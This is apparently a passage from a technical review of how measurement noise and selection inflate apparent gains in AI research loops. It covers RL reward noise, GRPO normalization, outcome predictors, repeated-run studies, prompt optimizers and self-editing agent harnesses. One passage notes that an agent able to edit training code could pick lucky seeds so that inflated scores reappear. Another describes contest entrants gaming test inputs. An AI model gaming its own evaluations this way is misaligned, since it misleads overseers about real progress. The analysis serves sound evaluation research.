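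Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of noise with bias, an error in the reward that stays the same when the reward is computed again. They derive a bound on how far training ends from the best possible score. Smaller steps reduce the noise's contribution to this bound, but the bias's contribution doesn't depend on the step size or the length of training.

Some systems turn the result into a pass or a fail before using it as a reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a grader that passes some bad outputs and fails some good ones, with new random errors each time. The direction of learning depends on the pass rate for good outputs minus the pass rate for bad ones. When this difference is positive, errors slow learning but don't reverse it. When it is zero, the learner drifts, and when it is negative, bad outputs come to dominate. The predicted boundary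 at zero appeared in experiments that added artificial errors to the grading of Python programs written by a 3-billion-parameter model.

When experiments have two points of noise, an idea that truly raises the score by one point beats the baseline in 69 percent of runs, and an idea that truly lowers it by one point does so in 31 percent. The difference between these rates is 0.38, so by the equations in *Rate or Fate?*, a learner that proposes the two kinds of idea equally often would improve 38 percent as fast as it would with a perfect grader.

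Random errors in the reward may do more than slow learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that they leave accuracy permanently lower, though still above the reference model's. The two papers probably disagree because the equations in *Noise-corrected GRPO* tie the learner to a reference model, while the basic equations in *Rate or Fate?* do not. With that tie, a learner with a weaker reward signal would settle closer to the reference model.

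### When the noise stops cancelling

The noise cancels out only if it is drawn afresh each time an idea is rewarded. Suppose a developer instead runs sixteen ideas once, stores the results in a table and trains on the table for many rounds. An idea that got lucky in its single run then receives the same inflated reward in every round. The learner can maximise its average reward only by putting all its probability on the idea with the highest recorded gain, so it ends up with the same choice as someone who simply picked the top entry in the table.

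Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors that persist in this way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times over on 12,769 mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong. Accuracy on benchmarks was 8 to 10 percent lower than after training on correct keys. Earlier work suggesting that wrong keys did little harm used a dataset in which about 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. When half the keys were wrong, five modified algorithms did no better overall than the standard one. These included one that corrects for random errors in the reward, which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rate.

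Random errors on each attempt would have done less harm. *Rate or Fate?* implies that a grader that is right on most attempts moves the learner in the right direction on every problem, but a fixed wrong key moves it in the wrong direction on that problem every time, and correct keys for other problems don't cancel the error. The parallel with lucky experiments isn't exact, because luck in an experiment is unrelated to what the learner already believes, whereas the wrong keys came from the starting model's own mistakes. They rewarded answers it already tended to give, and its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct keys.

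Reusing old results isn't always a mistake. Russo shows that training a model to imitate a fixed set of successes moves it toward a well-defined target, the original proposer's behavior when it succeeded. His guarantees assume enough data to know that target exactly. Luck has little effect on the estimated target when there are thousands of records for each kind of idea, but it may account for most of the estimate when there is only one record per idea.

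Keeping only the top-scoring samples also stops good and bad luck from cancelling out. An idea's unlucky runs would normally lower its probability, but the filter removes them before the update. With the twenty equally good ideas from earlier, training only on the highest-scoring one raises the average luck in the reward from zero to 3.7 points. If all ideas are equally noisy, the better ones still pass the filter more often, so the learner moves in the right direction on average, but if some are noisier than others, it moves toward the noisier ones.

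Dividing rewards by their spread causes a different problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also erases the difference between a large gain and a negligible one.

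Suppose eight equally good ideas are each tested on 500 problems. Seven score 60.0 percent, and one gets a single extra problem right by luck and scores 60.2. The lucky idea is 0.175 points above the group average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that gap into a reward of 2.47, while each of the others gets −0.35. If the eighth idea had scored 70 percent, the rewards would be the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that the squared rewards in a group of G add up to G − 1, provided the scores are not all equal. So when the differences within a group are about the size of the measurement noise, chance decides which outputs get a large positive reward and which get a negative one.

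Dividing by the spread never magnifies noise without limit, because the noise is part of the spread. But in groups where there is nothing to learn, it scales the noise up to the size of a real difference, so those groups count as much as a group with a real discovery. If the noise is symmetric, the learner is still not pushed toward any of several equal ideas on average, but its random walk takes much larger steps.

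Experiments support this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a language model with rewards from a learned model of human preferences, which gives noisy and closely spaced scores. Dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 percent on a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on creative writing. It made little difference on mathematics problems graded right or wrong, as expected if the spread in those scores reflects real differences between answers.

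*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which agents worked on long tasks where success was rare and also received a tiny bonus for predicting what would happen next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus varied between attempts, and dividing by that spread made it the main reward. Of two training runs that differed only in this division, the one that used it collapsed. The same could happen with a batch of research ideas in which none works.

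One remedy is to divide by the spread of the whole batch of groups, which makes a group's influence proportional to its share of the variance. Another is to subtract the average without dividing, as Yang and colleagues do for their research agents. Neither removes the noise, but with either one, a difference of 0.2 points has much less effect than a difference of 10 points.

### Luck that repeats exactly

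Researchers often fix the random seed to reproduce runs and find bugs. If the hardware is also repeatable, a second run gives exactly the same score, which is easy to mistake for confirmation. Suppose a change that truly adds one point appears to add 4.7 because its seed was lucky. Ten reruns on that seed will all show 4.7, while ten on new seeds, with a standard deviation of two points per run, will average about one, give or take 0.6.

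Much of the luck in a training run probably depends on the combination of seed and idea, because even a minimal change to one weight can substantially change the result. Comparisons can therefore be unfair even when every candidate uses the same seed, since a lucky seed may not help all of them equally. When the execution reward is computed with a fixed seed, each idea gets the same bonus or penalty every time the learner proposes it, so the noise no longer averages out. This has the same effect as training repeatedly on a stored table.

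An agent that can edit the training code can also select among seeds, for example by trying sixteen of them with an otherwise unchanged recipe. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the best seed will score about 3.5 points above average. This gain will reappear whenever someone runs the agent's code as written, so it looks to the agent like a reliable improvement. It disappears if each evaluation uses a new seed that the agent doesn't control.

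### Choosing by predicted gain

Suppose a developer has avoided all of these problems and trained a predictor on every outcome, with fresh seeds and no memorising. The developer would naturally use it to forecast the gains of many untested ideas and pick the idea with the highest forecast. This new selection favours ideas whose merit the predictor overestimates.

An ideal predictor would not be subject to the winner's curse. If ideas with a forecast of two points averaged two points throughout the pool, so would an idea that ranked first with that forecast. Suppose, though, that an ideal predictor's forecasts would vary around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, and a real predictor adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest of 1,000 forecasts will average about 2.3 points, but the idea behind it will be worth half that on average. Forecasts take almost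 no effort to produce, so the pool can be far larger than any batch of real experiments, and the overstatement grows with the size of the pool.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examine the reasons people give for trusting such forecasts anyway. They looked at 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to choose a better decision and then reported how much it would gain. All but two based the reported gain on a predictor's forecasts, and 35 used the same model for this as they had used to choose the decision. The common defences were that the predictor was accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its forecasts matched outcomes on average, or that a separate sample had confirmed the result.

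Accuracy is a poor defence because it is an average over past cases, while selection picks out exceptions. In the case mentioned earlier, of an accurate predictor whose chosen option yields nothing, the outcome rises steadily with a single setting until near the top of the range, where it drops to zero. A learning rate can behave like this, since higher values often speed up training until the run breaks down. Suppose the drop comes at 99 percent of the range and the predictor is a straight line. Its typical error is only about 6 percent of the highest outcome. But the line keeps rising, so the predictor favours the maximum setting, where it forecasts 99.5 percent of the best possible outcome and the actual outcome is zero. A separate sample would not reveal the problem, because a straight line fitted to it would be the same line.

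A predictor of the right form can also fail. In the paper's example, an agency can settle refugees in place A or place B, and it has sent nearly all past arrivals to B. Employment depends on one personal trait and not at all on the place. Because the records contain almost nobody from A, they barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. To keep its estimates stable, the predictor uses regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty splits the trait's effect equally between a part that applies everywhere and a part that applies only in B. Forecasts for people in B remain accurate. But for anyone whose trait makes work harder to find, the predictor forecasts that moving to A would halve the disadvantage, though moving would change nothing. A second predictor, trained on separate data with the same penalty, makes the same mistake and so wrongly confirms the gain.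 If an outcome predictor's records came almost entirely from one small model, they would leave the same ambiguity about which ideas work on other models.

The paper then simulated refugee placement at a realistic scale, using 33,000 past cases and 43 locations, with outcomes set so that no placement plan could raise expected employment. A published method still estimated gains of around 60 percent. The size of the false gain varied with the type of predictor and the details of the simulation, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for other problems. The result also doesn't show that real placement plans are useless, and the researchers who had proposed one later estimated its benefits without relying on a predictor.

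The curse goes away if the forecasts are unbiased for every option that might be selected and the options are chosen and evaluated on different data. The estimated gain is then right on average. Plain averages are unbiased when the list of options is fixed and each has been tried directly, as in an ordinary A/B test. A predictor of the right form also gets closer to being unbiased as data accumulate, because the penalty matters less. Otherwise, the evaluation has to use real outcomes of the chosen options. Past records can supply some of these if the options were assigned at random with known probabilities, but when there are many options, few records match the choice and the estimate is very noisy.

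The paper treats a middling amount of data as the most dangerous, because it is enough to make a predictor look accurate but too little to check the options it ranks highest. Outcome predictors for research are probably in this range, since a lab may have thousands of records but hardly any that resemble its most promising new idea. Unlike someone working only from old records, the lab can test that idea with an experiment.

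## How much AI experiments vary when they are repeated

The noisier an experiment is, the less a lab can trust its result for the most promising idea. The examples so far have assumed a level of noise, but researchers can measure it by repeating the experiment, and several groups have recently done so.

### The noise floor in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research judgment on eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and adapting existing models. A person or a language model chooses the experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. Each attempt has a budget of 40 GPU-hours. In one part of the study, language models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments on four of the problems, using each experiment's description and earlier results from the same attempt.

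Problems are scored in different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each forecast's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If an attempt's scores had changed by 0.10 on average from one experiment to the next, a forecast that missed by 0.05 had a scaled error of 0.5. They capped scaled errors at 2 to limit the influence of very large errors, then averaged them.

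Forecasting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608. Forecasting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because each score is partly luck. To measure how large those errors would be, Jaffe and Sherburn ran each of 24 experiments nine times with fresh seeds. A forecaster who knew every experiment's true average score would still have an error of 0.211. They report that models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. The same improvement is about a third of the gap between 0.608 and zero.

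The real floor is higher, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the luck involved in turning a description into code.

The floor also gives a rough idea of how far to trust a single run. If the noise is normally distributed, an average miss of 0.211 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26, or 0.37 for the difference between two runs. Single runs will then put two experiments in the wrong order less than 1 percent of the time if their true difference equals a typical change in score, but about 39 percent of the time if it is a tenth of that. Many research problems are probably noisier, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems for low-noise scoring.

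In the reviewed transcripts, the people behind the strongest human attempts first measured the spread between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, rarely reran an experiment with a new seed, yet it used computing time an estimated 1.7 times as efficiently as the expert baseline (uncertainty range 0.75 to 3.7). Skipping reruns may do little harm on problems like these, where results vary little between runs, and it leaves more computing time for new ideas. It would probably do more harm on noisier problems.

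The expert baseline is also a selected result. At least two experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and the baseline is the best attempt on each. If three equally skilled experts attempt a problem, the best score will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their true level. The models' figures are averages over six attempts per problem, so the comparison somewhat understates how well the models did relative to the experts. Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, and its lead would probably be larger against a second attempt by the experts who set the baseline.

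### Repeated training runs

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix software problems and tested them on 500 real cases. They ran each of 78 experimental conditions with three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 percentage points, with a median of 1.2. They say typical improvements in this field are 1 to 3 points, so many reported gains are about the size of the noise.

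The best setting could also differ between seeds. Shen and colleagues compared training examples cut off at different points. With two seeds, the examples that kept about 95 percent of their steps gave the best results. With the third, keeping 92 percent was best, and the 95 percent version scored 2.2 points lower.

With noise of 1.2 points, a developer needs about 12 runs of each method before a one-point difference is twice its standard error, and 3 runs of each for a two-point difference. Shen and colleagues' table gives slightly higher numbers, 15 and 4. The formula beside the table gives 6 for a one-point difference, which would be enough only if the other method's true average were already known.

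Scores can vary this much even when a model isn't retrained. Shen and colleagues also tested finished models from other developers three times each, and the scores of two of them, GLM-4.5-Air and Devstral-Small-2, had standard deviations of 1.3 points. Much of the spread may therefore come from agents approaching the same task differently on each attempt.

Retraining a model the same way can change its score by several points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent several weeks comparing ways to train a model to reason in Greek before they retrained one version with only the seed changed. Runs with three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They judged this training noise to be about twice the error from the choice of test questions, the only error many papers report. The gap between the best and worst seeds was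 larger than any difference they had seen between single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of noise: the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation across runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Nearly all of the spread in scores comes from one low-scoring run. In that run the model did not give its answer in the requested format on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the other two, so it may have lost some points for formatting. Other measurements varied little. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The amount of noise therefore depends on what researchers measure as well as what they train.

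Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found a much wider spread when they trained a web-browsing agent to click a particular filter on a job site. Five training runs with different seeds produced agents that made the right click in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of test cases. In an earlier draft of the paper, they had concluded from a handful of failures that training could not teach this click.

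Teaching the same agent to stop once it had finished a task worked 97 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, compared with 35 for the click. Candidates in one study can therefore differ about sixfold in noise, and training on winners favours volatile ideas when noise differs in this way. The results for the click also clustered around 9 and 80 percent, so few runs came out near the average. Sahu and Pandey calculate that, with noise of about 30 points, a single-run comparison would show a true improvement of 7.7 points as a loss 33 to 44 percent of the time.

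*Phantom Gains* (2026), which tested methods for training a model on its own answers, also reports an effect that changed sign between seeds. On a set of 175 problems, training on the model's most common answers with one seed led it to solve 20 problems it had previously failed and fail 11 it had previously solved. With two other seeds, it gained 19 and lost 29, then gained 18 and lost 24. Another method, STaR, gained more than it lost with all three seeds. A lab that ran each method once could have concluded that both worked.

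### What has to change between repeats

Repeating an experiment reveals only the variation caused by random factors that change between runs. To separate these factors, Sahu and Pandey trained their agent on three independently collected batches of data, with eight seeds per batch. For the difficult click, the choice of batch accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for about 10 percent. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither factor explained. Scoring the same trained model again made no difference.

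The measured variation also depended on how new data was drawn. When samples came from a single batch instead of newly collected batches, the standard deviation fell from 36 points to 18, and near-total failures fell from three in ten runs to none in 24. A lab that reran the experiment on the data it already had would have underestimated the noise.

Rerunning an idea is different from rerunning the research agent that found it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) measures how much agents can speed up existing programs. Retesting the finished programs produced about a third as much variance as rerunning the agent independently, though with three runs this fraction is very uncertain. The rest of the variance between runs came from the agent's search. Only the variance from retesting is noise in the sense of the earlier formulas, because a faster program found on a second attempt really is faster.

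*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a problem where success depended on an unobvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. Someone rating the agent has to count the two runs that missed the change, but an outcome predictor should learn only whether the change works, which requires repeated tests of the change itself.

### Noise compared with real differences

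The same amount of noise can be serious in one project and harmless in another where the gains are larger. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a strong language model searched for better ways to set up a small one. The standard deviation of scores between seeds averaged 1.4 points, close to the figure in *SERA*, but the search raised scores by 13 to 32 points, which is too much for luck with the seed to explain.

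*DataDecide* (2025) uses small models trained on different mixtures of data to compare how much scores vary between seeds with how much they differ between mixtures. Some test sets were good at identifying the better mixture because scores hardly varied between seeds, and others because the mixtures' scores were far apart. On programming tasks, accuracy was useless for choosing between mixtures at this scale, but scoring by the probability the model gave to the correct answer led to the right choice about 80 percent of the time.

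A developer can get some idea of the noise without retraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how much a model's score changes between the last few checkpoints, the copies saved during a single training run. Test sets whose scores changed more between checkpoints also tended to vary more when the starting weights or the order of the data changed. Developers can therefore use a single run to compare how noisy test sets are, but not to tell whether a particular result was lucky.

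Reducing the noise can be more efficient than adding runs, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a version of a model stored in 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between seeds as the 16-bit version, so the number of seeds needed to support the same claim fell from 56 to about 7.

### Smaller gains late in a search

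Noise stays roughly constant during a search if the test and the training setup don't change, but the improvements usually get smaller. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published AI results. In the first two rounds, 70 percent of its changes improved the score, by 3.6 percent on average. From the sixth round on, 43 percent did, by 0.3 percent on average. Ji and Ding counted any measured improvement as a success, so both averages come from selected results and include some luck.

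A rough calculation shows what this can do to reliability. Assume that measured gains follow a bell curve in each period. The early figures then imply a mean gain of about 1.8 percent and a standard deviation of 3.5. The late figures imply a mean of −0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The logs don't give the noise, but if it is independent of merit it can't have exceeded 0.41 in the late rounds, because measured gains vary at least as much as their noise. Suppose it was 0.35 throughout. Reliability is one minus the noise's share of the variance:

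early: h² = 1 − 0.35² / 3.5² = 0.99

late: h² = 1 − 0.35² / 0.41² = 0.27

By the shrinkage formula, the average early success is truly worth almost all of its 3.6 percent. The average late success is worth

−0.07 + 0.27 × (0.3 + 0.07) = 0.03 percent

which is a tenth of what the log records. The result is sensitive to the assumed noise. At 0.2 instead of 0.35, late reliability would be 0.76 and the average late success would be worth about 0.2 percent. Reliability collapses only when noise makes up most of the remaining spread.

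Some evidence suggests the late results were not mostly luck. Ji and Ding asked language models to pick the better of two changes without showing them the results of either. When the models could see how similar earlier attempts had turned out, they were right on 83.5 percent of the late pairs for which they gave a consistent answer. No judge could be that accurate if the recorded results were pure noise. But crashes and invalid code counted as failures, and a judge may foresee those without knowing which of two working changes is better.

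Late in a long search, the changes being tested may have no effect at all. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) tested this case by renaming a variable in a small model's training code, which doesn't affect what the code does. A check that ran each version once accepted the new version as an improvement 8 times in 20, when chance alone would give about 10. Most records in a long search come from the late rounds, so a learner trained on the full log gets most of its examples from the period when results are least informative about whether a change helps.

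### What repeated runs cannot show

A faulty test can give the same wrong result on every run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained twelve versions of their models, and all twelve appeared to have lost some common sense, by 3.0 points. A result repeated this consistently would usually be considered solid. But when they asked the same questions in a format that restricted how the models could answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The original format had hidden an ability that every version still had.

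An entrant can also build luck into an entry, for example by hand-picking a seed, so that rescoring it gives the same inflated result. Zanolini and Le describe a public challenge, ECDSA.Fail, that scores circuit designs on 9,024 test inputs. The inputs depend on the submitted file, which includes a number that entrants can change without altering the circuit. Entrants could therefore try many numbers in private and submit the one that gave the easiest inputs. Of 400 accepted entries, 19 had improved in this way alone. Zanolini and Le propose drawing the test inputs after the entry arrives, from a source of randomness that the entrant can't control.

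## Controlled experiments on loops that keep whatever scores better

Repeating an experiment shows how much luck can affect its score. To measure how much luck adds to a loop's apparent progress, researchers have to use held-out items to rescore the versions the loop keeps. Hu and Tang designed their study around this rescoring, and it is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of loops that keep whatever scores better.

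### A model that rewrites its own instruction

In Hu and Tang's loop, a language model revises its own instruction, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of 16 to 256 items, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The loop uses the same selection set for all 20 generations. A held-out set of 600 items then gives an estimate of a change's real effect, with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

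The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 categories by the type of answer they require. In Banking77, it sorts customers' messages to an online bank into 77 categories by purpose. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

Hu and Tang began with exploratory runs, mostly three per configuration. These runs were flawed because the examples of mistakes came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied examples to learn from. For the main study, they took the examples from a separate pool, drew new held-out items and ran eight seeds of every arm. They also pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and tests before its first run. Without pre-registration, researchers can try several analyses and report the most striking one, which is another form of the winner's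 curse.

### Most rewrites did harm

In some of the exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, whether or not the loop had adopted it. On TREC, 75 to 100 percent of first rewrites beat the one-sentence original. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the instructions then in use, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. These figures changed little when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the small one.

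A loop in this position depends heavily on its measurements, but a score on 16 items is imprecise because each answer is worth 6.25 points. Hu and Tang tested the effect of this by choosing winners on 16 of the held-out items and scoring them on the remaining items. The winner's real advantage over the rest of its batch was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage. The selection formula predicted this fraction to within 0.034 on average, across all settings and set sizes, when they gave it the actual distribution of effects.

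### Apparent and real gains in the pre-registered runs

The table shows average results for loops that adopted any improvement. "Real gain" is the rise in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. Both are in points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
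|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap is the study's firmest result. It was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

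Using 256 items in the selection set instead of 16 made the final score more accurate on every task, but it clearly improved the instructions only on TREC. There, the 256-item loop finished ahead of its 16-item counterpart in 15 of 16 pairs of runs. On GSM8K, larger selection sets made no clear difference, and none of the loops gained much.

Hu and Tang had also predicted that loops with 16 items would lose accuracy on Banking77, where nearly every rewrite does harm. Three exploratory runs had lost an average of 5.4 points, but three runs were too few to rule out chance. The result did not replicate in the eight new runs, which lost 0.6 points on average. Only four of them lost any accuracy, while their selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points. The loss probably stayed small because the loops adopted only 12 rewrites in 160 generations. Five of those rewrites lowered held-out accuracy.

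*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) had found more damage in a similar loop. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions and tested them on 40 problems, answering with some randomness. When no substantial improvement was available, the loop adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them failed to raise accuracy on 120 separate problems. The weakest model ended 4.9 points below its starting accuracy. Hu and Tang's loop may have changed its instructions much less often because it scored each instruction only once on each item and stored the result. If the current instruction had a lucky score, it kept that score for the rest of the run.

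### Lock-in

Suppose the incumbent instruction would answer 50 percent of all possible questions correctly but happens to score 62 on the selection set. The model then writes an instruction that would answer 56 percent correctly and, with average luck, scores 56. The loop rejects the new instruction because it scored six points lower, even though it is six points better. As long as the incumbent keeps its lucky score, a new instruction with average luck has to be more than 12 points better to replace it. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in.

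The higher bar keeps out harmful changes as well as good ones, so it may do more good than harm when most proposals are harmful. It may also be lower than it looks, because two versions of an instruction tend to get many of the same items right, so a rewrite can share part of the incumbent's luck.

Luck inflated the incumbents' scores more as the pre-registered runs went on. After adjusting for the same gap in the starting instruction, incumbents scored on 16 items exceeded their held-out accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten. With 256 items, the average gap rose from zero to 1.7 points.

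The overstatement is also consistent with lock-in. For changes adopted in the first generation, when the items are still fresh, the selection formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by up to six points. For changes that replaced an incumbent chosen on the same items, the formula predicted 9.7 points, but the observed average was only 5.2. Lock-in would produce this shortfall because the loop subtracts the incumbent's lucky score from each new score.

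It is harder to tell whether lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements. In the exploratory runs that scored every rewrite, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61 percent in the first generation to 1.7 percent in the last ten generations. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50 to 16 percent, which suggests that the loops were rejecting many good rewrites. But nearly all of these late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so they may be noise. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32 to 2.3 percent, a drop similar to the one on the selection set.

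Hu and Tang also tried removing lock-in by drawing new selection items in every generation, in three exploratory runs on TREC with 64 items. These loops adopted twice as many changes as three loops that reused their items, and 39 percent of the changes did harm, compared with 25 percent when items were reused. Their real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the loops that reused items. Reusing items seems to have protected the loop, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs on each side and the loops with new items had fewer valid rewrites per generation.

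### Better starting points and prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, which makes a loop look more useful than it would be in practice. When Hu and Tang gave the task to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC whatever the size of the selection set, and nearly all of the gain came from the first rewrite. So they restarted the loop from a good instruction that the model had written in an earlier run, and only 5 percent of its rewrites on TREC then helped.

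Hu and Tang also measured two published tools that improve prompts automatically. GEPA uses a language model to propose new instructions based on failures in small batches of training items, then returns the instruction with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of candidate instructions at the start, then searches it for the one that scores best. Both tools use the validation set for selection, and Hu and Tang added the 600 held-out items. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model proposed the instructions.

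| System and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, good start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, good start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, good start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
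| GEPA, good start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, every system's measured gain was larger than its real gain, often more than twice as large. When GEPA started from a good instruction, its validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The inflated scores are the ones the tools use internally. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't show that they are inflated.

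A larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but did not improve GEPA's, probably because it left GEPA fewer answers for search. MIPROv2 chose from the same list of instructions in both cases, so more accurate scores could only help it choose. GEPA's runs from a one-sentence start were limited to 1,000 scored answers. With 256 validation items, GEPA used most of these to score candidates and found only three, whereas with 16 items it could study failures about ten times as often. The extra search seems to have made up for the poorer choices. Raising the limit to 2,250 answers did not change the result.

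Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the selection formula predicts. The formula assumes a batch of candidates that haven't already been selected, but GEPA builds new candidates from old ones that did well on the same validation items, so luck can affect the result at several points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of the instruction that happened to win from the performance to expect on new items if the whole tuning procedure were run again. A developer deciding whether to use GEPA on the next task needs the second figure, which the winner's validation score doesn't provide. In the paper's experiments on a general-knowledge benchmark, replacing the winner's score with an estimate of this expected performance could change whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

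Hu and Tang studied only instructions, with fixed scoring rules and no model larger than 27 billion parameters. None of their tasks involved writing code, acting as an agent, or training a model to test a research idea. A loop that trains models adds random variation from the seed, which should make the winner's curse worse if the ideas vary in quality as much as the instructions did. But it will often score each model on far more than 16 items, which reduces noise. The effect should have the same direction in research, but there is no reason to expect the same number of points.

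### Agents that edit their own tools and notes

Other researchers have tested loops that revise a model's harness rather than only an instruction. A harness is everything around a model that lets it act as an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let three models revise their own harnesses using results from 45 command-line tasks, picked the version that did best on 10 more, and tested it on a further 34. Average success on the 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the revisions. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points. The choice of harness was also very noisy, because each of the 10 validation tasks counted for 10 percentage points of the score.

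When the search and the test used the same tasks, much of the apparent progress came from repeated attempts. Over five rounds of revision, the agents solved 79.0 percent of the tasks at least once, compared with 82.0 percent over five attempts with the original harness.

The same researchers found real gains in long computer games, where the agent revised its harness for one game at a time and received detailed feedback as it played. On 25 games scored on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people, revising the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus improved on 19 of the 25 games. The scores with and without revision were both the best reached during a run, so both include some luck. Each harness also only had to work on the game it was built for.

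Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that browse the web and write notes for themselves after each task. They ran two note-writing methods three times each on 12 groups of tasks. In 17 of the 24 comparisons, success rates varied more between runs with the notes than without them. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without notes to 7.8 with them. Each comparison rests on only three runs, but the direction is fairly consistent.

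One example shows how a lucky result can become a lesson. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere, which occasionally gave an accepted answer. The agent recorded this method in its notes and used it on later tasks. The earlier the method entered the notes in a given run, the more often the agent used it. Grading errors did not cause this, because the notes drew on the correct pass or fail result for each task. The method usually fails, but the agent could not learn that from one success.

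The benefit of the notes also depended on task order. In the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, one method raised success by 1.5 points, a difference that chance could explain. In shuffled order, it scored 4.5 points below the same agent without notes. Ye and colleagues recovered about a third of this loss by giving the agent more information when it wrote its notes, such as the grading criteria and a list of actions the website didn't allow.

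### What an untrained model appears to learn

An experiment can also measure how much improvement appears when nothing has changed. *Phantom Gains* did this for language models trained on their own answers. It evaluated an untrained copy of the model repeatedly and treated the later evaluations as if they followed training.

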